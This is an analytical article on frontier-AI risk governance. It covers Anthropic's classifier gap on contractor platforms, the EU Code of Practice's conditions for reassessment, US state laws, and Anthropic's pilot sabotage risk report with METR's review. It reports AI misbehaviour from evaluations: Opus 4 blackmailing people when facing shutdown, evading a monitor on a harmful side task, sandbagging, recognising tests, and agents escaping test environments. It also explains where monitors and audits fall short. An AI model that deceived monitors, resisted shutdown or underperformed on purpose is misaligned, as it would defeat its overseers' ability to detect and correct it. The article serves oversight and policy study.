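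The Next Web does not report how Anthropic first noticed the gap. To look for harm afterwards, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these and deliberate red-teaming another 378, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse.

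This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, provided that Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations, but it is not evidence that the protection was adequate. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors during those months. People do try to misuse its models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

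Anthropic fixed the fault and changed its February 2026 verdict on the risk from "very low" to "low". The new verdict covers known kinds of weapon, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. The company admitted that its February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It also concluded that other similar faults were now more likely to exist. Mowshowitz regards that as the right lesson, and suspects that someone who got past the classifiers might well use a gap like this one instead of a jailbreak.

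A second incident came to light in April 2026 through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of where its models were deployed and to check that it could still run classifiers and monitoring in each place. The gap on the contractors' platforms opened the same month. An inventory of only the products sold to customers would have missed it, as would any amount of red-teaming on the public chat service. Testing the contractors' platforms on the first day with a harmless request that the classifiers were supposed to block would probably have exposed the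 fault.

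## European and US rules on stating when a risk judgement stops holding

Anthropic decided for itself which developments would make it re-examine its safeguards. In the European Union, several leading developers have promised to give a regulator a list of such developments when they release a model.

They made this promise by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier of capability. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, according to a statement reproduced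 with the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Each of these companies writes a Model Report, which is much like a safety case. The company has to justify in detail why the risks from its model are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" in which that justification would no longer hold.

### From the margin to the conditions

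A company begins by dividing each risk into tiers, which are capability thresholds under another name. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. In judging whether a risk is acceptable, the company must leave a safety margin for three sources of uncertainty:

- The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable.
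- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out the most the model can do.
- The safeguards may stop working because somebody circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

The word "deactivates" matters because a margin for jailbreaks alone would not have covered the setting that turned off Anthropic's classifiers on its contractors' platforms.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. As in the chemistry example, a margin wide enough for any one of these uncertainties may be too narrow for two at once.

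Measure 6.1 of the Code requires a company to name the attackers its security against theft and sabotage is designed to stop. At a minimum, these must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. The company must also plan for insiders, which the Code says include AI models, since a model might copy itself out of the company's systems. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

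No matching rule covers people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks, and testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the company's own scenarios. The company therefore has to think about who these attackers are, but it doesn't have to name the ones its classifier is meant to stop. Anthropic's 2025 protections similarly had expressly stated exclusions for thieves but none for users of the chat service.

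Under Measure 7.3, the company must describe the limitations of its safety measures. The Code's example is that training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

Many assumptions behind a risk judgement have nothing to do with how customers use the model, such as the assumption that its written reasoning is faithful enough to monitor. A careful company would include this among the monitor's limitations or the conditions under Measure 7.2, but leaving it out would not obviously break a rule. The Code does mention the problem in Measure 7.5, which gives reasoning that has become harder for people to read as an example of what the regulator may need to know.

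The conditions don't have to be measurable, although the tiers do. A company could write "if the model's capabilities increase materially", which would be true of any model and gives no number to check. "If more than one disguised request in 1,000 gets past the classifier" would be far more useful. The drafters could have required numbers wherever a company already measures the quantity. They had some reason not to require a number for every condition, since companies might then invent some of them.

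### When a company must reassess

Measure 7.6 tells companies what to do when a condition comes true. They must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed, for instance through further training or access to new tools.
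- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

Measures 7.2 and 7.6 together create something close to a trigger. The Code also requires companies to monitor their models after release, so they can notice when a listed condition occurs. Unlike a reactor operator, a company doesn't have to suspend anything as soon as that happens. It must restrict or withdraw the model "as necessary" once it finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will.

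If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full reassessment and update the report before offering the new version. Otherwise, it must do so within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. That exception is too broad for safeguards, because attackers may have improved while the model stayed the same. The company would then have to update the report only if it noticed that attackers had improved.

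### Adding a tool after release

Suppose the company with the chemistry classifier has signed the Code, and its model counts as posing systemic risk. Its Model Report gives 0.0005 expected attacks a year, below the limit of 0.001. One of the conditions the report lists is that answers could reach users by a route the classifier doesn't scan. The company now wants to add the tool that writes files.

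| Stage | What the company must do | Part of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the change | Start an update, because the tool is new and would make a listed condition come true | Measure 7.6 |
| Testing | Look for new routes to harm, and test the model with the tool attached | Measure 1.2, Appendix 3.2 |
| Deciding | Compare the risk, including a margin, with the limit, and hold back the tool if the risk is too high | Measures 4.1 and 4.2 |
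| Repairing | Improve the safeguards and assess the risk again | Measures 4.2 and 5.1 |
| Reporting | Finish the updated report before launch, with a log of what changed and why | Measure 7.6 |

With no scanning of files, expected attacks come to 0.1 a year, 100 times the limit. The company extends the classifier to files, but finds that it misses one disguised request in 2,000 there, compared with one in 10,000 in the chat. An amateur with 50 attempts now has about a 2.5% chance of getting an answer, and expected attacks come to 0.0025 a year. That is still too many. If the company bars people after 10 attempts instead of 50, the figure returns to 0.0005 and the original margin is restored. (All these numbers are invented.)

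The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days, so two rounds would take about eight weeks. That is a long delay for a file tool, and companies will be tempted to decide that a change is not "material", a word the Code doesn't define.

Suppose a customer connects its own file tool. The company has not deliberately changed the model, so the rule about finishing the report update before launch probably doesn't apply. The company has a reasonable time to update its report after it learns what the customer did. Until someone fixes the scanning, the customer's users can get unscanned answers.

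The company could prevent this by telling customers which tools its safety argument excludes, as a railway supplier must. The Code's transparency chapter requires some disclosure. When customers ask for the information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, developers must normally provide it within 14 days, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the text. But a customer who doesn't know that the classifier ignores files has no particular reason to ask.

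### Relying on an older model's assessment

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model, Appendix 2 lets the company skip testing by independent outsiders, the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The company compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on hacking risk.

The reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report to the regulator, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

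The newer model must then meet three requirements. First, the company doesn't foresee a materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible measurement error and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the company doesn't know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safety measures that could materially raise the risk.

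The Code seems to prevent small gains from adding up over several models, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment can't be the reference for the next one. The rule has the same purpose as the fixed baseline in an American change plan for medical software.

The rules are weaker for models from before July 2025, which can serve as references without ever having had the full assessment. This probably matters little for the most capable models of late 2026, which score far above anything from that period, but it could matter for cheaper, smaller models.

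In the file tool example, much depends on the first requirement. The tool would leave the model's chemistry scores unchanged, and the third requirement doesn't mention tools, so the company would have to recognise that files open a new route to harm. If it didn't, it could wrongly treat the version with the tool as similarly safe and skip the outside testing that might have found the mistake.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks were never acceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on the market during that time, even though its safety argument rests on a comparison that no longer holds.

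### Who has signed, and who can read the reports

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. Signing the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal duties.

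Companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They can't remove anything from the reports unless national security law requires it. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late from a company acting in good faith, but the company must send an interim version without delay. That version must include the justification and the conditions in which it would fail, so the AI Office should have both at about the time of release.

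The public is entitled to much less information. Companies need to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the conditions from Measure 7.2.

A good argument for some of this secrecy is that a precise account of when a classifier fails would help attackers. The argument is weaker for conditions that customers control, such as which tools they connect, because customers need to know those limits to stay within them.

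### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

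The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments in response, and asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions closely match the Code's grounds for updating a Model Report.

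Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December, though publicly it said only that it was assessing their replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If they are right, the regulator may be unable to penalise a company whose containment fails before release, even when the failure harms outsiders.

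The regulator also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about test results. Verification would take staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

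### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and apply safeguards. They must update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a summary of their risk assessments.

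The law contains no equivalent of Measure 7.2. The nearest provision requires the framework to describe what would prompt the developer to revise it and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer can meet that duty without stating when its safeguards would stop working or which assumptions they depend on. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew its classifier failed with a certain tool and published only the successful tests might break this rule, but a court would have to decide.

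Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish the conditions under which a risk judgement stops holding, so customers in either place may have no legal right to see them. California does require developers to publish their frameworks, and the EU requires them to write the conditions down.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version, which closely follows California's law, in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers will have to publish a framework and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also requires transparency reports and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, but it does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's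 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Since the amended act closely follows California's, it probably doesn't require developers to state the conditions of failure either. But it creates a new state office with the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That power might be broad enough for the office to add such a requirement without a new law.

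## Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and its thirteen conditions

Companies that sign the EU's Code send the AI Office a list of the conditions that would undo their risk judgements, but they don't have to publish it. In October 2025, Anthropic voluntarily published such a list in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025). The report argues that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through its own actions. It closes with thirteen claims on which the argument depends, each paired with an event that could undermine it.

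The report was a practice run, since Anthropic's policy required an argument of this kind only for models above a higher threshold for AI research ability, which Opus 4 had not reached. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were not claiming to have met a level of risk fixed in advance. They instead described the risk they found. In terms of the earlier formula, they gave an operating envelope but no *r*, and they gave no figure for *R* because Anthropic's staff could not agree on a precise probability. They conclude that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible".

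Anthropic defines sabotage as misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument therefore doesn't cover people who misuse the model to make weapons, or lesser faults such as flattering users.

### Three claims and nine routes to harm

Anthropic's first claim is that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. The model still made occasional mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and had tried to collect payments through account numbers it had invented.

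The second claim is that on complex tasks Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or what it has done, even when told to. In one test it had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It never succeeded when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, but it succeeded in 26% of attempts when it had a private scratchpad. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had elicited the model's full ability.

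The third claim is that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic conceded that the model might still act very badly in rare situations. In extreme simulated scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed people it believed were about to shut it down.

The team had hoped to make three separate arguments, similar to the arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control that Clymer and colleagues described in 2024. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why none was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models can do "a lot of quite scary things". The team couldn't rule out rare lapses in a model's behaviour. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for a convincing control argument.

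Anthropic instead examined nine routes to harm, asking how often the model would have to misbehave on each and how difficult the hardest step would be. Opus 4 could steal its own weights in only a few actions, but they would be difficult, so the first two claims give some reassurance. Holding back safety research by deliberately doing poor work would take only simple actions, but so many that the model is unlikely to carry them out without a persistent goal.

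Leaking company secrets takes one simple action, so none of the three claims helps much. Anthropic considered this the least well-mitigated route, but also the furthest from a catastrophe. In a small test, Opus 4 leaked nothing in 11 scenarios that Anthropic ran ten times each. Even if the runs were independent, 110 runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of nearly 3%, which is high for something that needs to happen only a few times.

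The claims also support one another. Because Opus 4 is poor at concealment, Anthropic can rely on fairly simple monitors and on what it sees in tests. A model better at concealment would weaken the evidence from both. Anthropic therefore called its findings on the model's capabilities, its findings on the model's goals, and its safeguards all load-bearing.

### The list

Several of the conditions refer to an alignment audit, a set of tests and human investigations used to look for hidden or dangerous goals. The thirteen conditions fall into four groups.

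| Group | What has to remain true | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model has no new abilities that cast serious doubt on the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 frontier progress, or much more of it happens outside readable text |
| Capability | The model is not dramatically weaker than its size and training suggest | Its scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning, then decline without a clear explanation |
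| Capability | Progress is gradual | A model has at least five times the reinforcement learning episodes of the last covered model, or gains from pretraining worth a fivefold increase in compute |
| Deployment | Many forms of monitoring make the model's behaviour visible | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a setting where one of the nine routes clearly applies |
| Deployment | People take part in all critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the important work in one area, and no expert routinely reviews it in depth |
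| Deployment | Ordinary security makes software backdoors (hidden ways in) difficult to insert and use | A model of similar ability inserts one that works, even if told to |
| Deployment | Ordinary security makes it difficult to steal the weights | A model of similar ability manages to copy them out |
| Evidence | Every widely deployed new model has had an audit and tests of related abilities | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use |
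| Evidence | Anthropic knows of no further coherent goals that would substantially raise the risk | A new audit or set of ability tests produces worrying findings |
| Evidence | The audit can find dangerous goals in models no more capable than Opus 4 | Researchers show that such a model can evade every method, or an audited model attempts something egregious |
| Evidence | The ability tests can detect skills, such as deception, that would defeat the audit | A new method brings a model's failure rate on a sabotage test below half that of Opus 4 |
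| Outside world | No major government relies on Claude in a way that lets it heavily influence high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on any language model in this way |
| Outside world | No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic can't or doesn't stop it |

Some of these events would give warning before any harm. The security conditions fail if a model succeeds in a test while following its testers' instructions. The condition on governments fails if officials come to depend on a competitor's model, because they might depend on Claude next. Anthropic treats an unexplained fall in a model's scores during training as possible sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), although lower scores would normally make the model look safer.

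### The five numbers

Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose any of the numbers. They are probably round figures meant to allow a minor update but exclude a new generation of models.

The first number, 5%, is in a footnote to the audit condition. Anthropic exempts a "patch" to a model it has already evaluated if the patch uses less than 5% of the compute spent on fine-tuning that model and Anthropic doesn't expect it to change the model's alignment. The expectation matters more than the percentage because small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment, as Anthropic warns in the same footnote. On a strict reading, the company can't apply the exemption twice in a row, because the second patch would start from a model that nobody had evaluated.

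The rule about halving the failure rate allows a model to get much better at evading the monitor. In the harmful side task, with neither extended reasoning nor a scratchpad, Opus 4 succeeded 17% of the time and failed 83% of the time. To break the condition, a new method would have to bring failures below 41.5%, so the model would have to succeed more than 58.5% of the time. If the method raised success from 17% to 50%, the model would evade the monitor almost three times as often, and the condition would still hold.

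The same rule is much stricter where a model already does well. In another sabotage test, the model can look for clues about which requests auditors will check. On the largest version, Opus 4 succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The failure rate therefore fell from 93.7% to 24.7%, much more than a halving. Anthropic called the improvement concerning but noted that the clues were easy to spot. Its rule allows for such explanations, since a lower failure rate counts only if it seems to reflect real ability and not a flaw in the test.

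The whole argument holds for only roughly three months of progress. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about four months later, so a new model that just kept pace with the frontier would already be outside the limit. Anthropic doesn't specify a benchmark for converting scores into months, and different benchmarks could give different answers.

The fivefold limit on training applies to the increase over the last covered model in real use, so two fourfold increases in a row would each pass, even though they multiply to sixteenfold. The three-month limit should prevent this because Anthropic measures it from Opus 4. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, the fivefold limit counts only the number of episodes. A model with four times as many episodes, each three times as long, would stay within the limit but get about twelve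 times as much practice.

The requirement for 25 technical staff is a rough proxy for the chance that somebody notices a problem. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each of the 25 independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting an act of sabotage. The chance that at least one does is then 93%. If each has only a 1% chance, it is 22%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since colleagues often trust the same tools. Anthropic found that most of its own users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let the agent change code without approving each change.

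### Opus 4.1 inside, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 outside

Anthropic checked each condition for Claude Opus 4.1, a moderate update of Opus 4, and found that all of them still held. It had run a lighter audit before release, and results on the harmful side task were no more concerning than they had been for Opus 4. The company expected the two models to behave similarly because of how it had built Opus 4.1.

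For six of the thirteen conditions, Anthropic said only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. This answer is sensible for the security of its servers but less useful for conditions on the outside world, because a government could start to rely on Claude even if Anthropic released nothing. Anthropic acknowledged that the passage of time would complicate later analyses.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 before it had finished the report, but the report covered neither. Anthropic said it left them out because Sonnet had additional capabilities and both models were more likely to recognise when they were being tested. The first reason fits the report's list of conditions well, since Sonnet's system card described substantial improvements in reasoning and mathematics.

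Test recognition matters because the audit supports the third claim only if a model behaves the same in tests as it does elsewhere. Opus 4 showed clear signs of recognising a test in about 5% of the conversations in its automated audit. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 was roughly 13%, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed the internal signals that accompanied this recognition, Sonnet misbehaved more often in some cases but remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

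Anthropic did not publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on one set of scenarios, in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. According to the system card, quoted by the software and AI blogger Willison, Haiku had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

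Haiku's exclusion is the most revealing use of the list, because the only reason Anthropic gave was that Haiku recognized when it was being tested, and no condition mentions this. The closest condition covers new abilities that would undermine the audit, but its examples are better reasoning and reasoning outside readable text. Anthropic could exclude Haiku because it had written down the general claim as well as the examples, and Haiku might have passed if the list had contained only numbers.

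Adding a number for test recognition would also be difficult. Testers can count how often a model remarks on being tested, but Anthropic expected that Haiku had also recognised tests without mentioning it. A low count may therefore not mean that the model is unaware.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could monitor about half of the conditions, most of them only partly. They can compare public benchmark scores, run published sabotage tests on a released model, and read studies that try to defeat alignment audits. They can see from a system card whether Anthropic audited a public model, but not whether it audited an internal model. News reports may reveal that a government or a competitor depends on Claude. Anthropic itself can see only some of this, because privacy rules restrict what it can learn about customers.

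The other conditions concern matters inside the company, such as who can see a model's work, how its scores changed during training and how well its servers are protected. Even METR, which saw the unredacted report, could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. Those estimates support the argument that experience with Sonnet 3.7 is a guide to Opus 4.

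Some conditions can be shown to fail only by testing them. Anthropic had no direct evaluation of whether an Opus 4 agent with an ordinary technical employee's access could steal the weights. Until someone runs such a test, a company can keep reporting that no model has stolen its weights. Anthropic's list includes no regular tests like those an American reactor licence requires.

Before Anthropic published the report, its audit methods had caught planted misbehaviour in two exercises. METR thought the planted behaviour was too common and too easy to trigger for this to show much about whether the audits would catch subtler kinds. In a later study, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, to test whether its audits would expose them. These models were overt saboteurs, so catching them would not resolve METR's doubt about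 subtler misbehaviour.

Eight of the thirteen conditions contain no number and depend on words such as "coherent", "critical" and "major". A number would not always help, since coherent goals, for example, would be hard to count. But Anthropic could have told at least its reviewers which research functions it considered critical, so that a later reader could check whether models had taken one over.

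### What the reviewers found

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the conclusion for Opus 4 and mostly agreed with it for Opus 4.1 and for any later model that meets the conditions. Anthropic revised the report in response to earlier drafts of the review, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three.

Two of the remaining three concern the gap between simple and complex deception. The second claim covers complex tasks, but METR argued that hiding a bad motive might be simple. A model could learn through training never to write the motive down, leaving little in its reasoning for a monitor to find. Recognising a test might be equally simple. If so, the model's weakness at complex deception protects the audit less than Anthropic supposed. METR still thought this unlikely to matter for a model as limited as Opus 4.

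The third issue is that Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. That difficulty depends heavily on the precautions in place. METR thought current systems might be capable of such sabotage if there were no precautions.

METR also doubted that Opus 4's capabilities were quite as limited as Anthropic suggested. With very expensive scaffolding, such as a program that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, the model might reliably complete software tasks that take an hour. METR didn't think this would make it capable of serious sabotage.

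#### An assumption missing from the list

The review's most useful finding came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to leave such thoughts out while still acting on them.

Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication, revised parts of the report, and said it had moved away from this kind of training in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

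Being able to read a model's reasoning supports the second claim and the monitoring on several of the nine routes, but none of the thirteen conditions covers how Anthropic trains that reasoning. A later model could therefore meet every condition even if its training had taught it to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. An outside reviewer with a separate list of assumptions found a problem that Anthropic's list would not have revealed.

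METR's checks also had limits. It managed to interview only one employee about the checklist, though it found no substantial inconsistencies. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication but made no changes.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a second review, with access to the same information as the people who wrote the report. The internal reviewers knew the company better than METR could, but they also worked for it. According to Bowman, the team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and disagreed with some of the framing, but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues add that both reviews raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

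### Other gaps

The thirteen conditions don't include the quality of Anthropic's monitors. An automated supervisor covered more than 90% of employees and ran on 10% of Claude Code's edits and commands, though each check included everything the agent had done up to that point. In tests where a monitor ran on every command, it caught 50% of one set of staged attacks and 70% of another. If Anthropic ran the supervisor on 1% of edits and commands in real use instead of 10%, it would miss more, but no condition would clearly fail as long as 25 technical staff could still see what the model was doing.

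Anthropic also lists each condition separately. A model could have two months of additional progress, four times the training episodes and a 40% lower failure rate on the sabotage tests, work where only 30 staff can see it, and still be inside all four limits. But it would be better at concealment and have fewer people watching it, and Anthropic's argument depends on both how good the model is at concealment and how many people are watching. The invented chemistry company had the same problem when it used up two of its margins at once.

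The list also doesn't specify who should check the conditions, how often, or what Anthropic must do when one fails. For a few of the larger changes, such as a jump in reasoning well beyond three months of progress, Anthropic expected to revise the whole report and approve it again. Otherwise, a failure only casts doubt on the argument pending further investigation, and doesn't oblige the company to withdraw or restrict a model. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were outside the report's scope, with their own assessments. This broke no rule because the report was a pilot.

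The report took about six months to produce. Most of that time went into finding out who would see a model misbehave, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond, which Bowman says meant talking to hundreds of people. Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025, five months after releasing Opus 4. By then Anthropic had two newer models that the report's argument did not cover.

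## Risk reports in 2026: from listed conditions to repeated assessment

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) requires a new report of this kind every three to six months, whether or not anything has cast doubt on the last one.

### What a risk report has to cover

Each report covers all models publicly available on a single coverage date. It includes an internal model only if Anthropic has decided, by publication, that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of models in an earlier report. Models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify.

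Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4, in July 2026, so that staff would not have to add very recent changes to a long document at short notice. As a result, some models wait longer for a risk report that covers them. The August report has a coverage date of 15 July and appeared on 14 August. The next is due by 14 February 2027, so a model released on 16 July could wait 213 days. Claude Opus 5 came out within weeks of the coverage date.

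Extra analyses partly fill this gap. Anthropic promises them for "significantly more capable" public models, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", whereas the 2023 version required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

How far one model appears to be ahead of another can depend on the measure. The August report describes an internal model called Model 2, which was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on one index of general capability. Mowshowitz converts that to about a month of progress, though he suspects the index understates the model's capability. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That gap of 12.5 percentage points might be significant, even though a month's lead doesn't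 sound like much.

The policy is stricter about safety techniques. Once Anthropic describes a technique in a risk report, it must either keep to the description or record the departure and report it, usually in the next risk report. Readers can therefore treat the description as a list of the deployment conditions the rating is based on. But if Anthropic switched off a monitor the week after publication, readers might not hear about it for six months.

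The policy sets no maximum level of risk. Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify whatever risk it finds, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. In its first report under the policy, in February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". In the earlier formula, a judgement about benefits now replaces *r*.

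Outside review is compulsory only when both the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also demand a review. According to Mowshowitz, it did not demand one for the August report.

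### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

The old policy tied each capability threshold to a set of protections. Anthropic found that when a model came close to a threshold, it could be impossible to tell whether the model had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

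Anthropic applied stronger protections anyway, as it had with Opus 4, so the threshold still worked inside the company despite the ambiguity. According to Anthropic, the problem was that a developer unsure whether it has crossed a threshold has a weak case for asking competitors and governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

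The protections required at later levels were probably the harder problem, because they might be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Under the old structure, an ambiguous test result could have obliged Anthropic to stop work until it met a standard that nobody could meet. The company could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

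In version 3, Anthropic instead separated what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also replaced its lists of specific controls for future models with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make and the people that argument must cover. For models that can automate AI research, those people include malicious employees with the highest levels of access, and the controls should restrict even the chief executive. This threat model is clear, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard on its own.

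Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they could never commit to strict ones. But he wants them to need a much stronger justification, especially when a decision is pending. A company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to disregard a crossed threshold, and he would like it to honour the threshold even then. He now expects developers to reword a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obviously dangerous model that stays below one.

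Anthropic's reasons also apply much better to some limits than to others. It may be impossible to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in biology, but a company can count the staff who see a model's work or check whether a classifier is running, so the difficulty of measuring capability doesn't justify dropping limits on deployment.

#### A threshold that kept moving

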